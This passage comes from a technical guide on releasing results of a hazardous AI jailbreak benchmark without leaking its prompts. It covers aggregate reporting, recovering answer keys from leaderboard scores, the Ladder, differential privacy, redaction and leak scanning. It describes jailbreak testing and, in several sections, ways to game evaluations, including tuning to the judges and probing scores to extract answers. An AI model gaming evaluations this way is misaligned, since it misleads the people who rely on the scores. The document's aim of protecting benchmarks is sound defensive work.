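| By model and category | Geography: Ash 50%, Birch 100%, Cedar 0%. Other subjects: Ash 100%, Birch 50%, Cedar 75% | Which geography item Ash missed, and which other items Birch and Cedar missed |

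If geography were a dangerous subject, readers who saw only the scores by model would worry most about Ash, although Birch scored higher in geography. The finest level would correct that mistake, but it would also reveal individual marks. Birch's 100% and Cedar's 0% in geography show that Birch got both items right and Cedar got both wrong.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had to choose between these levels in October 2026, when it published a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that anyone can download, using 264 hazardous requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as privacy, hate and indiscriminate weapons. Each model received every request in its plain form and in disguised forms, and a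 panel of AI judges marked the responses as safe or unsafe.

The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.

That average combines very different results for smaller and larger models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Results also varied by category. For violent crimes, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Because every category has 24 requests, the overall rate counts an unsafe answer about weapons the same as one about defamation.

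| | Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and gap; rates by hazard and by broad type of jailbreak, with all models pooled | Each model's results by hazard or by type of jailbreak |
| Test material | Broad types of jailbreak | The specific jailbreaks, the disguised prompts and the code |
| Marking | The stages, scoring rules and error rates | The judge models, their prompts and their thresholds |

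MLCommons keeps the withheld evidence for authorised auditors. It keeps the judges' details private because developers could otherwise tune a model to score well with the judges without making it safer.

Nobody can take back a published result, so Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible. They judged each release by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, they considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the content has a lawful use. They also considered how skilled the likely attackers are and whether those attackers mainly lack information or materials.

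MLCommons has different reporting plans for the two categories that received the closest scrutiny. It expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results for indiscriminate weapons, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and depend on specialist knowledge. Child sexual exploitation is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

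Pooling withholds useful information from honest readers. A company choosing among the eight models can't find out which is weakest on the hazard that matters most to it. A capable attacker loses less, because anyone can download these models and test them privately. The policy mainly hinders people who would have used a published ranking but wouldn't run their own tests.

For now, MLCommons withholds each model's results for every hazard, including those that sound harmless. It adopted a member organisation's proposal that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error, a condition the current benchmark can't meet.

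### Why 24 prompts are too few

For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 24 prompts and a 20% unsafe rate, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 36%. If two models scored 20% and 40% on separate sets of 24 prompts, the margin on the difference would be about 25 points, and a reader couldn't tell which was safer. Reducing the margin on a single 20% rate to 5 points would take about 246 prompts.

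The formula fails when a model gives no unsafe responses, because the margin is then zero. A model whose true rate of unsafe responses is nearly 12% still has about a 5% chance of giving none on 24 prompts.

Maple and colleagues collected more than 24 responses per model and hazard by disguising the same requests in several ways. But ten versions of one request are less informative than ten different requests, because a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others. If each of the 24 requests has ten versions and the correlation between versions is 0.5, the 240 responses are only about as informative as 44 independent ones, and the margin of error at a 20% rate is about 12 points instead of 5.

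None of these margins include the judges' mistakes. Checked against human marking, the judges passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. Readers can't use these rates to correct the headline results. If the judges had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in the main run, the benchmark would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even if every response were safe. It reported 18.65%, so false alarms must have been much rarer in the main run than in the sample used to measure them. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the error may vary between models, hazards and conditions. The judges also give only a verdict of safe or unsafe, with no measure of confidence.

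Withholding imprecise results is reasonable on scientific grounds alone, since a ranking of eight models on 24 prompts would mostly reflect chance. MLCommons plans to publish more detailed results for most hazards once it can include proper margins of error.

### Working backwards from totals

Pooled results can reveal more than their publisher intends. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests per hazard, giving 192 responses, and all 11 published baseline rates correspond to whole numbers out of 192. The 1.56% rate for violent crimes is 3 out of 192. At least five of the eight models therefore gave no unsafe responses in that category, and no model gave more than three, or 12.5% of its 24 responses. Readers still can't tell which models gave the three unsafe responses.

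Comparing two total scores can reveal whether a model answered a particular item correctly. Suppose a model gets 31 of 50 items right. The evaluator then drops one faulty item and reports 31 of 49. The model must have got that item wrong, since a right answer would have left 30 of 49. Publishing percentages doesn't hide this, because 62.0% becomes 63.3% if the answer was wrong and 61.2% if it was right.

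Readers can also recover a missing category by subtraction. If MLCommons had left out only the violent crimes row, readers could have worked out from the overall rate of 11.08% that 234 of 2,112 baseline responses were unsafe. The other ten categories account for 231 of these, so the remaining three must be in violent crimes. To hide one category, an evaluator has to hide at least two or withhold the total.

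The same problem arises when the list of models changes. If MLCommons added a ninth model, kept everything else the same and reported 8 of 216 for violent crimes, readers would know that the new model had given five unsafe responses out of 24. An evaluator can avoid this by adding several models at once or changing the prompts.

A developer who can submit answers repeatedly can work out the correct ones from the total score, even if the evaluator changes nothing. They change one answer, resubmit and check the total. If it rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. For a question with four options, an unchanged total means the answer is one of the other two, and one more submission shows which. A 500-item test with yes-or-no answers would take at most 501 submissions.

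Some scoring methods reveal several answers at once. Many competitions ask for probabilities instead of plain answers and score them with log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the contestant gave to the correct answer. For example, a contestant might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on one yes-or-no question and 0.6 on another.

| Correct answers | Log-loss |
|---|---|
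| Yes, yes | 0.31 |
| Yes, no | 0.51 |
| No, yes | 1.41 |
| No, no | 1.61 |

The four scores differ, so one total reveals both answers. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes using this method in a real contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to sort 512 medical images into three categories and could submit up to five times a day. Whitehill chose probabilities that gave every combination of labels a different score, and so learned up to six labels from each submission. Whitehill learned all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions and ranked fourth out of 848 contestants without trying to classify the images. Whitehill fell to 225th in the final ranking, which included images that the earlier scores had not covered.

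Honest contestants can learn a lot from aggregate scores too. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's entry in a contest to predict whether a model that has solved a maths problem would still solve it after rewording. On a hidden set of 14 cases, predicting "no" every time scored 7. The team then predicted "yes" for one model's cases at a time. The score rose to 8 for two of the four models and fell to 6 for the other two, which showed whether "yes" or "no" was the more common answer for each model. The 17 scores the team collected were consistent with only two possible patterns of hidden answers.

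An attacker can also score well without being certain of any particular answer. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attacker who submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. Each kept list is only slightly better than chance, but combining them partly cancels their errors. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 items, the combined list would score about 61% on average. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of this attack, the combined list did no better than chance on 8,000 other items.

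All these methods expose marks and answers, but never the text of the questions. Hiding the text protects less when the attacker already has the questions, for instance from prompt logs. A total score can then confirm a correct guess, much as a published hash of the answer would. A developer could deliberately use totals this way only if the evaluator kept reporting scores for slightly altered versions of the same model.

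Over many years, scores can also reveal what kinds of items a test contains. If a program that handles only symmetrical patterns raises a contestant's score, the hidden test must contain such patterns. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a contest on visual reasoning puzzles disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles between 2020 and 2024. Its developers feared that contestants had gradually adapted to those puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed separate sets for interim and final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the resulting sets of 120 puzzles each. The organisers keep the final set fully private, but commercial model providers have received the interim puzzles through their online interfaces.

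### Group sizes, rounding and submission limits

The simplest defence is a minimum group size, such as 20 items and five models for every published figure. The rule must also cover the differences between published groups. Groups of 50 and 49 items both pass, but if they differ by a single item, readers can subtract one score from the other to find the result on that item. If the evaluator drops ten items at once and Ash's score goes from 31 of 50 to 25 of 40, readers learn only that Ash got six of the ten right.

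A score of 0% or 100% reveals the mark on every item, however large the group. The evaluator can report "below 5%" or "above 95%" instead.

Rounding hides small differences. If MLCommons had rounded 1.56% to 2%, readers couldn't have told whether the count was three or four. But one answer can still change a rounded score. With 500 items, 312 right answers round to 62% and 313 to 63%, so an attacker who has reached 312 can test answers one at a time until the score rises. Even very coarse rounding can fail to hide a one-item difference. To the nearest five points, 31 of 50 rounds to 60% and 31 of 49 to 65%.

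Blum and Hardt show that the majority-vote attack still works when the evaluator rounds scores to the nearest 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test items. That is about 4.5 percentage points for a 500-item test and 20 percentage points for a 24-item test. At the time, Kaggle rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001.

A daily limit on submissions only slows an attacker. Whitehill's attack needed about three weeks at five submissions a day. A permanent limit is stronger because it can keep an attacker from ever recovering the whole answer key. A 500-item test has 501 possible totals, so each total carries at most about 9 bits of information, while a key of 500 equally likely yes-or-no answers contains 500 bits. An attacker therefore needs at least 56 totals to recover the whole key reliably. Attackers can open extra accounts, though, so the evaluator has to know who is behind each submission.

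Whitehill recommends basing final results only on items that have never been used to compute an interim score. Contestants could still recover the answers to the interim items, but those answers wouldn't help them win. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the answers themselves are harmful, so the evaluator also has to limit the interim scores.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep a public leaderboard accurate however many times people submit. The evaluator chooses a step, say two percentage points, and follows three rules:

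1. Mark each new submission privately.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, show the old score again.

Suppose the best published score is 62%. If a new submission scores 63%, the published score stays at 62%, but if it scores 64.2%, the published score rises to 64%. On a 500-item test, changing one answer moves the real score by only 0.2 points, so an attacker who does this usually sees no change in the published score. An attacker just below the next step can still learn something from a single change, but the published score can rise at most 50 times because each step is at least 2 points.

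With ordinary scoring, the possible error in the best published score grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make it ten times as large. Under the Ladder, the same increase raises Blum and Hardt's limit on the error by only about a quarter.

A fixed step is hard to choose, so they also offer a version that calculates the step from the submissions. The evaluator compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and publishes the score only if the improvement exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of items. Suppose two submissions to a 500-item test differ on 40 items. The evaluator publishes the new score if the new submission is right on 24 of them and the old one on 16, but not if the split is 23 to 17.

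When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant. The Ladder is less effective against someone with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

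A more basic problem for safety evaluators is that the Ladder publishes only improvements. If a developer's new model refuses fewer dangerous requests than the old one, the leaderboard keeps showing the old, better result. The evaluator would have to report any decline separately.

Publishing scores by category also weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a model can set a record on one weighting of the categories without setting one overall, so more submissions receive a response. With a fixed number of categories, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of items needed to keep the best scores accurate. If the number of categories also grows, even slowly, the same increase in submissions can require ten times as many items.

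Allouah and Duchi tested this on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. A simulated attacker created thousands of submissions by sending each question at random to one of two real models, then combined the submissions that had done well on the leaderboard. They counted a false winner whenever the combined submission came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

| | Overall records only | Category scores |
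|---|---|---|
| False winners on HELM Lite, a benchmark with ten tasks | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Average over four benchmarks | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The attacker in the right-hand column saw a submission's category scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it in every category. Even with that restricted feedback, the attacker produced a false winner nearly every time. The attack used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than most developers would make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary work. They also propose a version of the Ladder that handles several categories and adds random noise to the scores it publishes.

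### Adding noise to a total

Differential privacy can hide the mark for a single question within a total score. An evaluator chooses a privacy setting ε (epsilon) and adds enough noise to the total that changing one mark multiplies the probability of any published result by at most *e*^ε. At ε = 1, someone who thought the model equally likely to have answered a question right or wrong can become at most 73% sure after seeing the score. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 52%.

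Changing one mark moves the share of right answers by 1/*n*. The evaluator therefore draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of

1 / (*n* × ε)

About 95% of draws fall within three times the scale.

| Items | ε | Scale of the noise | 95% of the noise falls within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 500 | 0.1 | 2 points | 6 points |
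| 24 | 1 | 4.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 24 | 0.1 | 42 points | 125 points |

With 500 items and ε = 1, the added noise hardly matters, because a 20% rate already has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. With 24 items, the same ε widens the margin for that rate from 16 points to about 20, and a smaller ε can make the score meaningless.

These figures cover one published score. To report several, the evaluator has to divide ε among them. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (2025) gives the example of ten systems tested on the same private data, each with a setting of ε/10. If MLCommons wanted to publish eight models' results on 24 prompts with a total ε of 1, each model would get an ε of 1/8, and the scale of the noise would be 33 points. Pooling the models doesn't solve this if the aim is to hide everything about a prompt, because one prompt affects eight of the 192 marks.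 The scale is still 4.2 points, compared with 0.5 for hiding a single mark.

The evaluator can use much less of this privacy budget by naming only the system with the highest noisy score. This suits a contest, but on a test of dangerous knowledge, naming the top scorer would identify the model of most interest to an attacker.

The evaluator should also draw the noise once and reuse the same noisy score. If it added new noise for each request, a reader could average 100 replies for the same total and reduce the noise to a tenth.

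### What totals prevent outsiders from finding

Aggregate scores protect a test partly by making it hard to examine. Nobody outside MLCommons can tell why three models appeared safer when the requests were disguised. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the requests, or answered in a form that the judges couldn't read. Maple and colleagues say that their results don't distinguish between these explanations, but someone with the individual responses could start checking them.

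*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish the items, test conditions, responses and scores whenever they legally and ethically can. The researchers built the OpenEval archive to show that this is practical. They converted results from existing collections to a common format that records the original question and the exact prompt the model received.

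They then used the archive to examine MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. For each item, they calculated how often models got it right and how closely success on it correlated with success on the rest of the test. Many of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items they examined were very easy for the 72 newer models in the sample, so they no longer helped distinguish between these models.

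Models that do well on the rest of a test usually do well on a good item too. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest of the test. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and some models with good overall scores did worse on them than weaker models. This pattern can indicate an ambiguous question or a mistake in the answer key. An aggregate score would not reveal the problem, because one bad item among the 567 examined changes a model's score by less than 0.2 points.

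The analysis also raises doubts about scores by subject. The researchers looked for groups of MMLU-Pro items on which models differed in similar ways. The four main patterns seemed to follow the kind of reasoning required, such as calculation in several steps or simple recall, and items within physics or psychology could belong to quite different groups. A physics score may therefore combine several abilities that the evaluator should report separately. The researchers describe this part as exploratory. They used GPT-5 to suggest what each group had in common and revised its labels by hand.

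The estimates of difficulty and discrimination look more reliable. When the researchers repeatedly drew 72 models from a pool of 122, the new estimates had average correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 with the originals. But many models share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated test-takers would be.

### Whether hashed rows would be enough

An evaluator could try to satisfy both sides by publishing each item's score under a hashed identifier, without its text. This would support only some of OpenEval's analyses.

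| Task | Are hashed rows enough? |
|---|---|
| Find items that are too easy, or that strong models tend to fail | Yes |
| Find groups of items on which models behave alike | Yes, but not the reason |
| Find a wrong answer key | They show which items to check, but someone has to read those items |
| Check the marking | No, because this needs the responses |
| Judge whether the test measures what it should | No |
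| Remove test items from training data | No |

The items in the deduction test fell into groups according to which animal was the correct answer. Hashed rows would have shown the groups, and a column of coded answers, with A for "sheep" and B for "wolf", would have shown that the items in each group shared a correct answer. But readers would still have needed the questions to see why that was a flaw.

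Hashed rows alone don't meet the position paper's standard. Replacing the question with the word "withheld" would fit OpenEval's format but not serve its purpose.

The paper includes options for tests that can't be public. Evaluators can embargo the data, hold back some items, or give access only to people who register and accept conditions on how they use the data. An embargo doesn't make dangerous answers safe, and holding items back helps only if the rest are fit to publish, so verified access is the most useful option for a hazardous test. The public could analyse the hashed rows, and approved researchers could read the items that looked suspicious. According to the paper, though, nobody has yet shown how well such controls work in practice.

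If MLCommons published hashed rows with hazard labels, anyone could add them up and recover each model's results by hazard, which MLCommons withholds. Without the labels, readers could calculate only each model's overall rate, which is already public. However, someone with candidate prompts could still match them to rows by comparing response patterns.

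## Redacting examples and checking a release for leaks

Scores alone do not show readers what a test asks of a model, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to publish one redacted example. The usual method is substitution. The evaluator replaces each sensitive name, quantity or step with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the question alone. Here is a harmless cookery question before and after:

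- After boiling an egg for six minutes, what should a cook do to stop the yolk from setting?
- After boiling [FOOD] for [TIME], what should a cook do to stop the yolk from setting?

The second version still shows that the question describes a procedure already under way and asks for the next step. But "yolk" reveals that the food is an egg, and anyone who cooks can guess the time to within a minute or two. If the evaluator also replaces "the yolk" with [PART], the remaining words still suggest eggs, because few other boiled foods have a part that cooks want to keep from setting. Redacting the question further, to "After [STEP] for [TIME], what should [PERSON] do to prevent [RESULT]?", hides the egg, but the question could then describe almost any procedure and no longer shows how hard the original is.

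The evaluator can test a redacted example by asking people and models who haven't seen the original to fill in the blanks. For a hazardous subject, at least one of those people should be a specialist, who will recognise more from the context than a general reader. Each example also needs its own placeholders. If [FOOD-1] has a yolk in one example and comes by the dozen in another, readers can combine the clues.

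Search engines can also help a reader fill in a blank. If the question's author took a phrase from a textbook, searching for the words around the placeholder may lead to the page with the missing word. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes a defence against this for documents about people. A program takes every phrase of up to eight words that survives redaction and counts how many documents in a collection contain it. Any phrase found in fewer than a chosen number of documents is then reworded.

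### What BioDisclose releases and what it restricts

*BioDisclose* tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical details when a request disguises its purpose. Its researchers wrote 24 scenarios and presented each in four styles with five wordings per style, which gives 480 prompts. They plan to publish the following freely:

- the risk categories and sanitised descriptions of the scenarios
- the prompt templates, with placeholders for the sensitive parts
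- the marking rules and the analysis code
- the aggregate results and some sanitised responses

The original high-risk prompts and the operational details of each scenario are available only on request. Applicants have to state their purpose, their institution and how they will handle the data, and they may receive only the part they need.

The researchers treat each model response according to how much it reveals. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for five models.

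| Level | What the response contains | Responses | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 and L1 | A refusal, or general concepts | 1,534 | After routine screening |
| L2 | Specific details or some of the steps | 809 | After redaction where needed |
| L3 | A complete procedure | 57 | Withheld |

A program assigned most of these levels. Two people checked 250 responses and found that the program had missed about 9% of those at L2 or above. Some responses with specific details could therefore end up in the top row, so "routine screening" has to include a real check for them.

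The researchers can release the levels without the text so that others can check the statistics. They can do the same with their notes on which of five critical details each response revealed. A count such as "three of five" is much safer to publish than the definitions of those details, because a reader could learn what to look for from the definitions.

The identifiers are deliberately readable. In C1-S1-AF-V2, the four parts give the risk category, the scenario, the style of request and the wording. A reader who sees this identifier beside an L3 label learns which kind of request worked on which subject, even if the prompt and response are missing. A hash for each prompt would hide this, but also which 20 prompts belong to the same scenario. Analysts need that grouping to calculate margins of error. A random code for each scenario and another for each prompt would keep the grouping and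 hide the subject.

The templates also carry a risk, because 20 of them supply the wording of all 480 prompts, apart from the blanks. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a model can do well on new questions because it has learned their pattern. A developer could train a model to refuse anything that resembles the 20 templates, and the model's score would improve even if it handled other dangerous requests no better.

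### Scanning for protected questions

Careful redaction of one example achieves nothing if the original is in another file of the same release. An evaluator can check for this automatically by searching every file for short runs of words from the protected questions:

1. **Normalise the text.** Convert everything to lower case and remove punctuation, so that small differences in format don't hide a match.
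2. **Cut each question into overlapping sequences.** With five-word sequences, "In which year did the Berlin Wall fall?" produces "in which year did the", "which year did the berlin", "year did the berlin wall" and "did the berlin wall fall".
3. **Hash each sequence** and store the digest with the question's identifier.
4. **Process every file in the release in the same way** and look up each digest in the stored list.
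5. **Block publication if anything matches,** and have someone inspect the match.

Comparing even very large collections is manageable. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of wireless engineering problems, one workstation compared about 311,000 stored sequences with 12.9 billion from scientific papers.

The evaluator should also confirm that the scanner works, because a broken scanner can miss leaks and make a release look clean. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of mathematics problems, found no overlap with the tests it used. It then planted 71 problems that should have matched, and the scanner found all of them.

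### How long the sequences should be

Short word sequences cause false alarms. "In which year did the" appears in many history quizzes, so a scan for five-word matches would block a lot of harmless files. Thirteen words is a common length. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of computer-generated textbooks, flagged a document for a single shared 13-word sequence.

A scan for long word sequences misses questions shorter than the sequence. Every question in Quiz-6 has eight words or fewer, so a 13-word scan could not find any of them in a release. In the *ResearchMath-14K* check, 19 of 1,097 test problems were too short for 14-word sequences and 51 for 18-word ones. The researchers reported these as impossible to check instead of counting them as clean.

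Small edits can also hide a question from a scan for long word sequences. If a model repeats a 60-word question but changes every tenth word, no unchanged run is longer than nine words, so a scan for 13-word matches finds nothing.

Developers who clean training data have several ways to deal with these problems. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a check that combines 13-word and 7-word sequences and ignores common phrases, such as standard lists of answer options. For *MixtureVitae* (2025), a training dataset, researchers removed exam instructions and very common words before matching. The tool used for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, starts from one match and searches in both directions, tolerating some mismatches along the way. It then weights each sequence by its rarity:

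overlap = total weight of the shared sequences / total weight of all the question's sequences

Suppose the four sequences from the Berlin Wall question have weights of 1, 4, 5 and 5. "In which year did the French Revolution begin?" shares only the first, so its overlap is 1/15, or 7%. "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" shares the last two, so its overlap is 10/15, or 67%. A threshold between these values would flag the reworded question but not the harmless one.

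An evaluator should set the threshold lower than a developer would, because an evaluator who misses one copied question may have published it permanently. Missing one among billions of documents only slightly inflates a developer's score. An evaluator who gets a false alarm loses only the time needed to look at it.

Searching for shared word sequences misses full paraphrases and translations, whatever sequence length is chosen. "In welchem Jahr fiel die Berliner Mauer?" shares no five-word sequence with the English question. Such copies still do damage. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a fairly small model's scores to the level of GPT-4. If a question is dangerous because of the knowledge it contains, a good translation is just as dangerous.

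To find paraphrases, the evaluator can also search by meaning. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes using embedding search after a search for eight-word sequences. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that embedding search also flags many passages that aren't paraphrases, and that a language model could identify the real ones more accurately. An evaluator with hazardous questions should run these models on its own computers so that no outside company sees the questions.

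Answers need a separate search. A search for long matching sequences will miss a one-word answer such as "Volga", and a search for that word would flag every file that mentions the river, so people have to check short answers in context.

### Why the list of sequences must stay private

Publishing the hashed sequences so that others can scan their own files can expose the questions, because the sequences overlap and an attacker who knows one can work out the next. Someone who guesses "in which year did the" can confirm it against the list, then try "which year did the" followed by each of 50,000 common words until "berlin" matches. Recovering the remaining three words takes at most 150,000 hashes, which the computer that reversed the New York taxi codes could compute in less than a second.

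The first sequence is harder to guess when sequences are 13 words long, but a redacted example can reveal it. An attacker who has the first 13 words of a 60-word question can find the other 47 by computing at most 2.35 million hashes, which takes about 13 seconds on the same computer. The attacker can also use the list to recover redacted words. If a one-word placeholder has 12 known words beside it, trying every common word in the gap takes 50,000 guesses.

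Readable sequences are even riskier to publish. Gallé, a researcher at NAVER LABS Europe, describes experiments on rebuilding documents from tables of five-word sequences and their counts. The method recovered passages that were certain to be in the original, averaging 55 words and running up to 650. Removing the rarest sequences did little to prevent this.

Even a list made with a keyed hash should stay private, in case the key leaks.

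### How models put the questions back

The project behind *When Self-Consistency Backfires* had a strict rule against storing test questions, so it kept only hashes of its prompts. It ran small language models dozens of times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics.

Before publication, a scan for hashed word sequences found 5,669 matches in 198 files and blocked the release. A scan of the full set of raw files found 20,376 matches. The matches came from saved model reasoning that restated the questions, not from prompts stored by mistake.

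The rule covered everything the researchers wrote to the files but not what the models wrote. Any project that saves full responses to a protected test can have the same problem, even if it handles the prompts more carefully. Deleting the first paragraph of each response wouldn't be reliable, since a model can repeat the question at any point.

The project split its release into two datasets. The first is open and contains no questions, but it has the derived data needed to reproduce every number in the paper. The second contains the raw responses, including the reasoning, and researchers must request access on the same terms as for GPQA. Anyone can check the calculations, but outsiders need permission to check whether the program extracted the models' answers correctly.

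GPQA restricts its questions to prevent contamination, not because they are dangerous. The raw responses that approved researchers can read contain little that could help someone cause harm. A hazardous test released in the same two parts would need much stricter conditions on the second part, because the responses might contain dangerous answers as well as the questions.

### Other places where questions hide

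Angulo and colleagues list several places where an AI agent can find answers during a test, including earlier and later versions of a program's code, configuration files, and leftovers in containers, the packaged environments where tests run. They cite evidence that coding agents score lower when they can't see later versions of the code, which may contain the solution. If an evaluator publishes the same folders, people can look for answers there too.

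| Place | What it may contain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and error messages | The full prompt from a failed request | Publish only the type of error |
| Version history | Questions that someone deleted later | Start a new repository with no history |
| Configuration files and containers | Answers, marking rules or solved examples | Rebuild them from approved files |
| Notebooks and spreadsheets | Saved outputs or hidden columns | Clear the outputs and export only the visible data |
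| Figures and PDFs | Screenshots, or live text under a black box | Remake the figure and run text recognition on it |
| File names | A topic or answer, as in "berlin-wall-1989.json" | Use the public item codes |

A text scanner will miss many leaks. It can't read a screenshot without text recognition, it may skip compressed archives, and a file name is usually too short to match the sequences it searches for.

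### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique piece of text that an evaluator puts in test files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training data. If a model later reproduces the string, its training data probably included a file that contained it. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. Nusrat put a canary string on every item in MedPhysBench.

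The canary string has no effect if a developer ignores it. The LessWrong post reports that models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the BIG-bench string, and that Google chose to filter out the text of benchmark questions instead. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this works better, because people often copy a question without its canary. But a developer needs the questions to filter by their text, so for a private test, a canary may be the only marker the evaluator can safely share.

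*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, sets out how to look for a canary in a model's output. Its 28-character string appears in the public repository and on every private item. The program first looks for an exact copy, then for a near match, using

similarity = 1 − (number of character edits / length)

The leak check flags any text that scores at least 0.85, so it still catches a match with four wrong characters out of 28, but not one with five. The highest score on 528 pieces of text that should have been clean was 0.31.

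The researchers call the canary string "a tripwire, not a contamination test". A match shows that text from the benchmark reached the model's training data or its prompt, but not that the model memorised any answers. Finding no match proves little, since a paraphrase of the benchmark would not contain the string. Using the same string in public and private files makes a match harder to interpret, because the model may have seen only the public repository. Separate strings would show which copy leaked, and a different string for each approved recipient could help identify the source of the leak.

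By the time a model repeats a canary, the leak has happened. Canaries also don't stop people from reading dangerous questions. Before release, the evaluator can search for the private string to find files that someone copied whole, but this search would have caught the GPQA leak only if the prompts had contained the string and the models had repeated it.

### A pass depends on who tried to break it

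An evaluator who tests a redacted example by asking a model to fill in the blanks has tested it only against that model. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, examined this problem in texts about people. They used language models as adversaries, asking them to guess details such as a patient's sex from edited medical cases. Their leakage score was

(*p* − *π*) / (1 − *π*), with negative results counted as zero

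Here *π* and *p* are the probabilities the model gives to the right answer without the text and after reading it, respectively. If reading the text raises the probability from 50% to 80%, the score is 0.6. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is zero, which looks like perfect privacy.

To show the flaw in this, the researchers built an editor that changed words revealing a patient's sex to their opposites, such as "he" to "she". The editor misled the adversary about 74% of the time and ranked as the most private of those compared on the same medical cases. When the researchers told the same adversary model about the rule, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%, although the text hadn't changed.

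An evaluator could make the same mistake by replacing every country in its examples with the next one in the alphabet. A model asked to name the real country would confidently give the wrong one, so the redaction would seem to work, but anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse it. A placeholder such as [COUNTRY] has no pattern to reverse.

Duong and colleagues also checked how much the choice of adversary mattered for ordinary edits. Changing the model family altered 124 of 504 verdicts on whether one edited text was more private than another. Only five of those changes reversed which text was more private, while the other 119 changed whether the difference was statistically clear. In one comparison on court judgments, blanking words out scored as more private against two of four models and rewriting them scored as more private against the other two, though the differences were small.

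These experiments concern personal details, so the percentages don't apply to test questions, but the reporting advice does. An evaluator should name every adversary it used, including any that gave a different result, and state whether each knew the redaction rules. The test should include the strongest model available.

### A pre-release checklist

The order matters because a change made after the final scan can introduce a new leak.

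1. **Start with an empty folder.** Copy in only the files and fields approved for release, instead of deleting sensitive files from a working folder.
2. **Separate the responses from the scores.** Keep raw responses out of the public folder unless someone has reviewed them for both restated questions and dangerous content.
3. **Redact the examples.** Replace sensitive names, quantities and steps, then reword any rare phrases that lead back to a source.
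4. **Try to undo the redaction.** Use a specialist and several models, and tell at least one of them the redaction rules.
5. **Clean the surroundings.** Remove logs and version history, rename files and check what the identifiers reveal.
6. **Add a canary string** to the public files, different from any used in private ones.
7. **Test the scanner.** Plant protected questions in a private copy of the folder, including one inside an archive and one in an image, and confirm that it finds them all.
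8. **Scan the real folder.** Unpack the archives, extract text from the images and list any questions too short to check. Search by meaning as well as by exact words.
9. **Have a person inspect the results.** They should read every match and a random sample of files with none, and check short answers and figures by eye.
10. **Fix any problems and repeat the whole scan.** When it passes, record a hash of every file and publish those exact files.

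## Letting outsiders check results without publishing the questions

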